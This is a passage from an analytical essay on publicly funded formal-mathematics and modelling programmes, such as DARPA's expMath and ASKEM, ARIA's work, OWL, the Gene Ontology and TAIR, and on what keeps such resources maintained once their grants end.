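Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If 300 manuscripts had no Lean proof and an expert needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person about 12 years.

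A Lean proof mostly settles whether a paper's result is true, but the formal statement may not mean what the paper claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. A correct formal version is "for every number N, there is a prime p such that p is greater than N *and* p + 2 is prime." If someone carelessly writes "*if* p is greater than N, *then* p + 2 is prime" instead, the statement is trivially true, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. A person has to read the statement to notice the error, but that is much quicker than checking a 50-page proof.

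Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that an association for "human mathematics" objected to OpenAI publishing so many files at once, calling it a show of power, and asked researchers to suspend work with the company. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist on UCLA's expMath team, shared the association's statement.

### What expMath can still add

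The case for expMath's Automation area is now fairly weak. DARPA signed contracts for it about five months after ARIA had cancelled its own machine-learning competition as unnecessary. Private systems have since solved open research problems, which seems harder than restoring a lemma that somebody has already proved. These systems may already be close to DARPA's targets, although nobody has published a score on its tests.

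A university platform will add something to private investment only if it does a job that free tools don't already do. The UCLA team is building an open-source platform that any mathematician could run and alter, while OpenAI has not released the model behind its manuscripts. But other companies give away tools or fund free ones. Meta released both its textbook library and the software that wrote it, and Harmonic donates to the non-profit organisation that maintains Lean (Lean FRO). These gifts make commercial sense, since a company that sells AI for writing proofs benefits when the proof language is free and the library is large.

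DARPA has not yet committed most of the money. As of HigherGov's record, DARPA had obligated only $442,900 of UCLA's $5.05m, about 9%. It could still ask the Automation teams to work on something the companies neglect.

One candidate is translating formal proofs back into mathematics that people can understand. A formal proof contains every step, including many that a mathematician would leave out. In an example on Shafto's slides, formalising one theorem took 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper had only 19. Picking out the few ideas that matter is becoming more valuable now that AI-written proofs run to millions of lines. However, Google DeepMind also wants its systems to explain themselves to mathematicians, so DARPA would not be alone in working on this.

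The case for public funding is much stronger in the Evaluation area. A company can easily pay for a test of its own system, but outsiders have good reason to doubt the result. In February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, which set AI systems ten research problems that its members had solved but not yet published. Mohammed Abouzaid, who started the project, complained that tech companies tend to recast research questions into forms that suit current technology (Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026)). AI companies sometimes pay mathematicians about $5,000 for a test problem. Abouzaid had declined one such offer because he thought there should be a "broader, independent and public effort" (The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026)).

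First Proof shows that mathematicians will do some of this work without DARPA. But its ten problems can't cover much of mathematics, and a problem is no longer secret once its answer is public. A funded programme can produce new problems every six months, which matters when scores on a benchmark can rise from 5% to 97.6% in little more than a year.

In a more ambitious project, the Irvine team will bring together about 20 mathematicians for four days, twice a year for three years, and measure whether AI helps them make progress on unsolved problems (UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI*). Companies have little reason to pay for this, since AI might turn out not to help. The project also goes well beyond what DARPA first asked for. DARPA wrote in its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that evaluations would focus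 on fully automated systems and that it needed human subjects only to confirm that AI is faster.

The study may be too small, though. If the mathematicians work in teams of four, the six workshops will produce 30 attempts. If half the teams use AI and it doubles their chance of real progress from 20% to 40%, the researchers should expect three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be luck. They will need a finer measure than whether a team succeeded. The AI systems will also have changed between the first workshop and the last.

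DARPA could also find out fairly cheaply what its money adds by checking in 2029 how many of the unsuccessful teams did the work anyway, with other funding or by joining a company. It received 43 bids and selected 13 teams, so about 30 proposals failed. It should look most closely at the proposals that narrowly missed out, because the winners were presumably better to begin with. Tao said expMath was "definitely a different type of project" from his usual research (UCLA, 2026), which suggests that the grant changed what at least one person works on.

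### Why mathematicians built a library

Mathematicians built much of formal mathematics before private investors arrived, because they had a problem that a proof checker could solve. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, and his colleagues took more than a decade to be satisfied that it was right. Shafto calls trust the "core bottleneck in mathematics" (Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*).

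Lean gives the job of checking proofs to a small program called a kernel. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. This makes it easy to accept work from strangers. If an unknown student sends in a proof, the library's maintainers have to decide whether the theorem is useful and correctly stated, but they don't have to check the argument. They would need more information to accept a failure rate for transformers, such as which transformers it covers, who counted the failures and for how long.

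The shared library, mathlib, has grown to about 2 million lines since 2017, with contributions from more than 600 people. Most of what a contributor adds is useful to somebody else, because facts about prime numbers, for example, are the same everywhere. If 600 engineers each modelled their own substation, their models would have little in common. mathlib's contributors were also its users, so they knew which lemmas were missing and did not need a programme to make up for missing users. Many presumably had university salaries, though, which in many countries come partly from public money.

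The companies built on this. In 2024, a team of mathematicians that included Maryna Viazovska began formalising her Fields Medal-winning sphere-packing proof and wrote a detailed plan of the argument. Gauss then played a decisive part in completing the formalisation, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

AI companies also had the reason Dalrymple gave, which is that checkable proofs are valuable for training AI systems. Axiom trains its prover with checkable proofs (ZenML).

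Even so, mathematicians are a small market. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom sees mathematics as a place to develop skills it can transfer to software. Some demand already exists there. Microsoft uses Lean to verify cryptographic code, and a team at Google is building a tool that lets programmers write Lean specifications beside the riskiest parts of their code (Lean (2026)). But investors are betting that this demand will grow much larger, and the slow spread of seL4 is a reason for caution.

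In November 2026 Axiom, a private company, announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry that volunteers have been writing since 2005. An expert takes between a day and several weeks to formalise one page by hand, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. Even at a day a page, the job would have taken about 30 person-years. The formalisation has about 16 million lines, eight times as many as mathlib, and somebody will have to keep them working as Lean changes. Maintaining code on that scale might be a better use of public money than building another system for writing proofs.

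### What carries over to the world

DARPA deliberately left the physical world out of expMath. When a prospective bidder asked about applications in science, engineering and software, the agency replied, "This program focuses on pure math." It would not consider software verification when evaluating the results. The solicitation lists climate models and food security among the problems that better mathematics might help solve, but none of the programme's tests measures progress on them.

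Some of the results should help anyway. A certificate for a power grid relies on general theorems about probability and differential equations, and a modeller can build on those theorems if they are already in a library. Partial differential equations are especially useful because they describe heat, fluids and electric fields. Lean still needed work in this area, and in October 2025 mathematicians spent a week at a workshop in Berkeley formalising the subject in Lean (Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*).

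Translation tools should also carry over, since a grid operator's rules are in ordinary English and someone has to turn them into a specification. The deleted-lemma test might carry over as well. An evaluator could delete one assumption from a model of a machine, such as the lower bound on the stress level, and see whether an AI system detects the gap. The test would need a model that people had already checked against a real machine, and few such models exist.

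The checker's verdict is what doesn't carry over. For water moving slowly and smoothly through a round pipe, the Navier–Stokes equations imply that the flow at a given pressure is proportional to the fourth power of the pipe's radius. If limescale narrows the radius by 10%, the flow falls to

0.9⁴ = 0.656

of its former value, a drop of about 34%. Lean could check every step of that derivation. It could not find the limescale, and an engineer who used the radius from the original plans would get a perfectly valid proof of the wrong flow.

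The advantage in training carries over only partly. Some predictions can be checked quickly. For example, a model of half-hourly electricity demand has 17,520 results a year to learn from, so an AI system could improve at that task without much human help. But rare faults will still take years to produce even a few results.

Shafto has considered how far formalisation might spread into science. His slides describe quantum computing as amenable to it, which makes sense because the field already has an exact mathematical theory. They describe behavioural science as "not amenable", since its theory is so limited that it isn't clear what to formalise, yet he thought the biggest potential gains were there. Part of ARIA's lockdown example falls into this category, because a city's electricity use during a lockdown depends on what people choose to do at home, and mathlib has no lemmas that predict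 those choices.

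## Earlier public programmes for world models and what outlasted their funding

Safeguarded AI and expMath are still running, so we have to look to older programmes to see what happens to a publicly funded tool after the money stops. DARPA has paid for a language for describing the world (DAML), for models of food crises (World Modelers) and for software that assembles scientific models (ASKEM). None aimed at proofs about the physical world, but each raised the question of who would maintain the results. Biologists have kept two comparable resources going for more than 25 years, one with grants and the other, since 2014, with subscriptions.

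### A language for agents that biologists adopted

DARPA started the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) programme in 2000. People wrote web pages for other people to read, so a program looking for a physiotherapist could do little more than search for the word. James Hendler, who ran DAML, wanted authors to add statements to their pages in a language with exact meanings, so that software agents could act on them. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Hendler, Tim Berners-Lee and Ora Lassila imagined agents that compared clinics and booked a patient's course of treatment.

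People use such a language to write ontologies that a computer can reason about. Someone might state that every transformer is a piece of electrical equipment, that every substation contains a transformer, and that nothing is both a transformer and a building. A program called a reasoner can then work out that every substation contains electrical equipment, and reject an entry that lists one object as both a transformer and a building. But the language cannot express how a transformer's temperature changes over time, so it covers only part of what a formal world model needs.

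DARPA's researchers soon began working with a European group, partly funded by the EU, that had a similar language called OIL. In 2001 they published a combined version. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, based the Web Ontology Language (OWL) on it, made OWL a standard in 2004 and revised it in 2009. By the time DARPA's programme ended in about 2006, W3C had taken long-term responsibility for the language. W3C also published a companion language for describing web services as a proposal in 2004, but never made it a standard.

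Few of the agents that were supposed to use OWL appeared in those years, and most websites never adopted it, but biologists did. The Gene Ontology Consortium publishes its description of gene functions in OWL and other formats (*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025). Its members began that description in 1998, before DAML existed, so they already had material to encode when OWL appeared, just as companies already had data to store when Codd proposed relational databases. The 2009 revision also added a restricted version of OWL that reasoners can process quickly, which suits very large biological and medical vocabularies.

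OWL takes fairly little work to maintain. The meaning of a statement like "every transformer is a piece of equipment" does not change, so the standard can go for years without revision. The editors, reasoners and checking tools around it need more work, but the people who rely on them have a reason to do it.

The history of DAML (DARPA Agent Markup Language) is encouraging for ARIA, because a public programme started a language that found users its founders had not expected. But those users already had content to express in it. DARPA also intended its language for agents, which gives some reason to doubt Ammann's expectation that AI agents will be the heaviest users of ARIA's. The comparison is imperfect, since AI agents now exist and can read a language's documentation.

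### Turning reports about hunger into a model

World Modelers, which DARPA was funding by 2018, came closer to modelling the world itself. It aimed to help policymakers prevent humanitarian disasters or respond to them quickly, according to American Institutes for Research's *DARPA World Modelers*. It focused mainly on East Africa, where food shortages interact with conflict, migration and fuel prices. Data there are sparse, and an analysis could take months or even years.

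The programme combined two kinds of modelling. Some researchers built software that read reports and turned sentences such as "drought reduces harvests" into a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Others linked numerical models of crops, water and markets.

The arrows in a causal diagram are often not enough to answer a question, because someone also has to find how large each effect is. Drought makes grain more expensive by reducing the harvest, but it can also make meat cheaper by forcing herders to sell their animals. Suppose a family spends 70% of its food budget on grain and 30% on meat. If the price of grain rises by 20% and the price of meat falls by 10%, the same food costs the family 11% more. If the price of meat falls by 50% instead, the food costs 1% less, even though the arrows are the same.

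DARPA gave $13m over four years to MINT, a project in which Yolanda Gil's team at the University of Southern California worked on linking models of the environment, farming and society. In *SAUCE and Security*, Charles River Analytics announced another four-year contract, worth over $4.4m, for software to help analysts deal with uncertainty in causal models.

Models of food crises are very hard to evaluate. Severe famines are rare, and a good forecast may lead governments to send food, which makes the forecast look wrong. A fair test would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the food, and the latter can only be estimated with another model.

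An open-source platform that researchers first built for the Horn of Africa under World Modelers has survived. CSIRO, the Australian agency that disbanded the seL4 team, describes it in *Linking agriculture household and transport modelling for national Food Security* and offers it for studying pest outbreaks, road closures and changes in farming elsewhere. A government would still need local data on households and roads to use it.

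Other parts ended when their funding did. Michael Puma led a World Modelers project at Columbia University that combined models of how people produce, transport and eat food. It ran from December 2018 to February 2022, and Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning* lists it as inactive.

Puma's expertise outlasted his grant. In January 2025 the American government froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET, the famine early-warning service that aid agencies rely on, went offline. Columbia Data Science Institute's *How a DSI Scholars Team Leveraged AI* quotes Puma as saying that his and his colleagues' first reaction was to "get something up and running to fill the gap". That suggests they had no finished system from World Modelers ready to take over. FEWS NET has since returned, but its shutdown shows that even a widely used service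 can suddenly go offline when it depends on a single government for funding.

### Rebuilding epidemic models faster

The COVID-19 pandemic gave DARPA a more specific problem. Its 2021 call for proposals, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)*, reports that dozens of simulators appeared early in the pandemic with assumptions that outsiders could not inspect. Changing a simulator could take weeks, and by then researchers might have learned something new about how the virus spread.

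The ASKE programme had produced some useful tools before DARPA set up ASKEM as its larger successor. DARPA (2021) reported that Galois had worked with government officials to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions. Local planners could then see which model best estimated demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

ASKEM was to last 42 months, in two equal phases. Its teams would develop software to extract equations and assumptions from scientific papers and code, build and modify models from those parts, and turn the models into simulations. Another team would combine everything in a single workbench.

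DARPA's own example shows why building a model from parts is useful. A standard epidemic model divides people into four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. If a modeller splits each group by 8 demographic categories and 50 American states, the model has

4 × 8 × 50 = 1,600 variables

Adding a vaccinated group creates 400 more variables, and a programmer who adds them by hand can easily miss one. ASKEM's researchers would instead keep the disease and the population as separate components, so that the modeller could add one group to the disease component and the computer would rebuild the combined model. DARPA also wanted each model to run in several ways, for instance as differential equations or as a simulation of individual people.

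These components have defined states and rules, so they are close to formal world models. ASKEM's teams had to check whether a model's code matched its documentation and whether the model respected known physical constraints, but they did not have to produce proof certificates.

| Measure | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of modifying a model | 50 times faster | Over 200 times faster |
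| Speed of handing a model to a new owner | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
| Mathematical frameworks supported | 4 | 6 |
| Variables in an extracted model | Hundreds | Thousands |

These are targets, not results, and DARPA defined them loosely. "10 times faster" means a job that took days to weeks would take hours to days. The hand-off target is the most interesting here because a model that only its author can change is unlikely to last beyond the author's grant.

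DARPA planned for an independent team to give modellers the same problems with and without ASKEM's tools. The team would also compare ASKEM's forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, with the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency. DARPA wanted ASKEM to predict what happened more accurately than the CDC's forecast every week.

ASKEM's intended users were scientists, graduate students and modelling groups in the Department of Defense. DARPA listed the CDC and NASA among possible sources of data and real problems, a much smaller commitment than being a customer. It also told bidders that "the focus of ASKEM is models and modeling, not the use case domains". That was sensible for a programme meant to produce general tools, but it left open who would need them after the tests.

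DARPA announced the teams in September 2022. Uncharted Software built the workbench, Terarium, which DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System* describes as a place for modellers to recreate, refine and experiment with models while writing little code. According to DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium*, the developers made 4,136 sets of changes to the workbench's public code, and the owner archived it on 7 April 2025.

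A 42-month programme starting at the announcement would have run until March 2026. DARPA had made the second phase optional, so the programme may have ended early, or the developers may have moved their work elsewhere. Crouch (2025) was still promoting Terarium on Uncharted's website in December 2025 and quoted praise for it from the journal *Science*. Anyone can still read the archived code, but users can no longer report errors there and expect a fix.

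### From DARPA's teams to ARIA's

ASKEM's most visible legacy may be people whom ARIA now pays. DARPA (2022) listed the University of Florida and the Topos Institute, which makes CatColab, among the ASKEM teams. According to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), ARIA was providing most of the funding for Topos's British branch by August 2025, and the branch demonstrated CatColab at a meeting of ARIA's researchers. ARIA's programme page also lists a project led by David Jaz Myers, a mathematician at Topos Research UK who works on how to join safety proofs.

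Galois is another link, since it worked on ASKE and later received ARIA money. But its ARIA benchmark concerns proofs about software, so the connection is mainly the company itself.

It is harder to say how much code passed from one programme to the other. CatColab and ASKEM both build large models from small parts, and Topos released CatColab in October 2024, about two years after joining ASKEM. That does not show that Topos reused ASKEM's code, but DARPA may well have helped fund the experience behind CatColab. DARPA might therefore deserve some of the credit for CatColab that ARIA cannot claim.

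Moving from one public funder to another kept specialists working on similar problems, as DARPA's later programmes did for the seL4 researchers. The move is weak evidence of demand, because neither funder has to use a model to plan for an epidemic.

### Five thousand papers a year

The Gene Ontology has had users from the beginning. Biologists who ran separate databases on flies, yeast and mice founded it in 1998 because they used different words for the same things. It now has 39,906 terms for what genes do, where they do it and which larger processes they contribute to. It also has over 1.1 million statements from experiments that link particular genes to those terms.

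Suppose a biologist finds 300 genes that are unusually active in a tumour. If 1% of all genes help to repair DNA, a random list of 300 would include about three of them. If the Gene Ontology links 30 of the biologist's genes to DNA repair, the tumour probably involves DNA repair. Biologists use this method so often that the Gene Ontology has become a standard tool.

Keeping it up to date takes a lot of work. Over three years, curators added findings from about 15,000 papers. They added 768 terms and removed 4,173. One set of terms described proteins as binding to parts of the packaging around DNA, without saying what the binding was for. Replacing those terms meant reviewing more than 2,000 statements by hand.

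The consortium has been simplifying the vocabulary, partly because users often complained that an analysis returned a long list of nearly identical terms. Without users, a funder would have had trouble discovering this problem, since each term could look reasonable on its own.

The consortium is also building causal models of how genes work together, which come closer to formal world models. It had 1,571 by July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. Researchers at PomBase, a database for a species of yeast, joined their models into one and used it to look for inconsistencies. If a cell cannot live without the product of a chain of reactions, and the chain has no alternative route, losing any gene in it should kill the cell. PomBase found apparently essential chains that contain genes the cell can live without. Either the model is missing a route or something in it is wrong,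 so biologists know which chains to check.

AI has made some of this work easier but has not replaced the curators. In one test, AI systems wrote definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since begun trying out an AI agent that researches and creates terms, while other software checks its changes. Newer AI should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be even harder to spot.

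The Gene Ontology core team's main grant is worth $9.5m from June 2022 to March 2027, or about $2m a year, according to HigherGov. NIH's *Gene Ontology Consortium and Knowledgebase* lists $2.28m for the 2024 fiscal year. The full cost is higher because other grants pay curators at contributing databases. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Annotation contributors*, the core team coordinates the work, and research groups that need the vocabulary help maintain it.

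Even this successful resource has to keep applying for grants, and its main grant has only months left. Its long-standing funder, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), has recognised that paying for upkeep through research grants is a wider problem. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources Concept September 2025* (2025) proposes funding the operation and maintenance of such resources separately from innovation, which would make it easier to support a database that works well but has little new to report.

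### A plant database that began to charge

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) collects what scientists have learned about the genes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists use much as medical researchers use the laboratory mouse. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it from 1999. In 2009 the NSF renewed the grant but decided to cut it by 25% a year until nothing remained in 2013. Bob Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price* puts the grant at $1.6m a year before the cuts.

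TAIR's users had written to the NSF to support it. According to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*, the agency's policy prevented its staff from reading the letters until after the decision. The NSF may have wanted to avoid rewarding whoever organised the biggest campaign, but the policy also kept some evidence of demand out of the decision.

TAIR first asked companies for voluntary sponsorship. Two agricultural companies and a research institute had signed up by late 2009, but voluntary payments could not replace the grant. Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016) concluded from this experiment, in *Sustainable funding for biocuration*, that voluntary payments raise less money than compulsory ones and reward free riders. TAIR's four remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began collecting subscriptions in January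 2014.

The new system charges for recent data. Anyone can see a few pages a month, and the data become free after a year. Universities pay according to how much they use TAIR, companies according to their revenue, and researchers in the poorest countries pay nothing. TAIR also sends its Gene Ontology statements to the consortium every month for anyone to use, so its subscribers help pay for a public good.

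Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, enough for curators to keep adding new findings at the same rate. Universities renewed 98% of the time. The heaviest users were the most willing to pay. By October 2015, 26 of the 57 institutions in the top band of use had their own subscriptions, compared with 46 of the 456 in the lowest band, although national and group subscriptions covered some others.

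Use of The Arabidopsis Information Resource fell surprisingly little after it began charging for subscriptions. Visits dropped by about 2% between comparable autumn periods in 2013 and 2015, from 401,471 to 392,242, while page views rose. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) credits the change with saving the database, and subscriptions still pay for it.

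TAIR is some of the best evidence for the public-goods view, because its users valued the database but most did not pay until they had to. It also shows that free riding can be reduced without a grant, since Phoenix solved much of the problem by limiting access to new data. That works for a database that curators update every week, but it would work badly for a language that needs as many users as possible.

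TAIR still received public money after it introduced subscriptions. Universities and other non-profit institutions provided 55% of its income, and the governments of China and Switzerland provided another 27%. Much of this presumably came from taxpayers, but no single agency could now close TAIR by itself. Subscriptions also spread the cost more fairly between countries. The United States had previously paid for nearly everything, although Americans accounted for only 21% of use in the year to August 2015.

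Reiser and colleagues warn that a newer or smaller database might not manage the same switch from public funding to charging users. TAIR had spent 14 years building its audience with NSF funding, and by then more than 60,000 researchers were using it every month. If it had charged from the start, it might never have attracted that many.

The NSF continued to fund some work on *Arabidopsis* data. With a British research council, it funded Araport, a portal launched in 2014 to which separate groups could contribute data and software. Araport was useful, but it relied on TAIR, whose curators the NSF had stopped funding, for many of its gene names and summaries. Araport's grant later ended too, and researchers at the University of Toronto took over parts of the portal.

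### Who paid and who stayed

| Resource | Users at the start | Yearly upkeep | Governance | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL | Software agents that mostly did not exist yet | Low for the standard | W3C | Organisations that use OWL, and research grants |
| World Modelers | Policymakers and analysts | Unknown | Separate research teams | Host institutions for some parts |
| ASKEM | Scientists and military modellers | Unknown | DARPA and its contractors | Uncharted for the workbench; ARIA for some of the people |
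| Gene Ontology | Biologists running databases | About $2m for the core team | Consortium of research groups | Continuing public grants |
| TAIR | Plant biologists | About $0.9m in 2015 | Non-profit organisation | Subscriptions |

The Gene Ontology and TAIR both kept their curators and had researchers who used their data every week. World Modelers and ASKEM had plausible potential users for their results, but what survived of the programmes seems to depend on whether a particular institution or company chose to continue the work.

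OWL survived even though its intended users did not adopt it, which is evidence against the missing-user view. W3C took charge of it early, and a language needs far less upkeep than a collection of facts. After five years without any work, OWL would still mean the same thing, while the Gene Ontology would be missing the results of some 25,000 papers.

ARIA's language is more like OWL, so ARIA could reasonably look for a standards body or a similar long-term home for it before 2027, even if few people use it by then. A model of a power grid is more like the Gene Ontology, and it needs somebody who will still be measuring the grid in 2035.

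### The databases that did not make it

Five cases are too few to show that having users causes a resource to survive, and these five are not a random sample. Biologists talk about the Gene Ontology and TAIR because both are still running, while a database that closed in 2003 may have left little more than a dead link.

Studying only the resources that survived can make early users seem essential to survival even if they made no difference. Suppose governments funded 100 such resources, 80 of which had real users from the start, and 38 of the 100 survived. If users made no difference, about 30 of the 38 survivors would have had users from the start, but so would about 50 of the 62 failures.

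A better study starts with a list compiled before anyone knew what would survive. Reiser and colleagues cite one that began with 326 biological databases from a 1997 catalogue. After 18 years, 62.3% of them (about 203) were dead. If they died at a steady rate, roughly 5% of the remaining databases were lost each year. The survivors tended to have long-term support from an institution or directly from a government, while many of the dead or dying ones had relied on temporary grants.

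That study is better evidence than the table, but it also has problems. A good database may attract steady money because it is good, in which case the money did not cause its survival. All 326 databases had also done well enough to get into the catalogue. The study covers biology, where researchers study the same genes and can use the same facts, unlike operators of different power grids.

Before Safeguarded AI ends, ARIA could publish a list of every tool and model the programme has funded, along with who uses each one, who maintains it and what that costs. In 2032 somebody could check which of them had a new release in the past year, and whether anyone outside the original team had asked for it.
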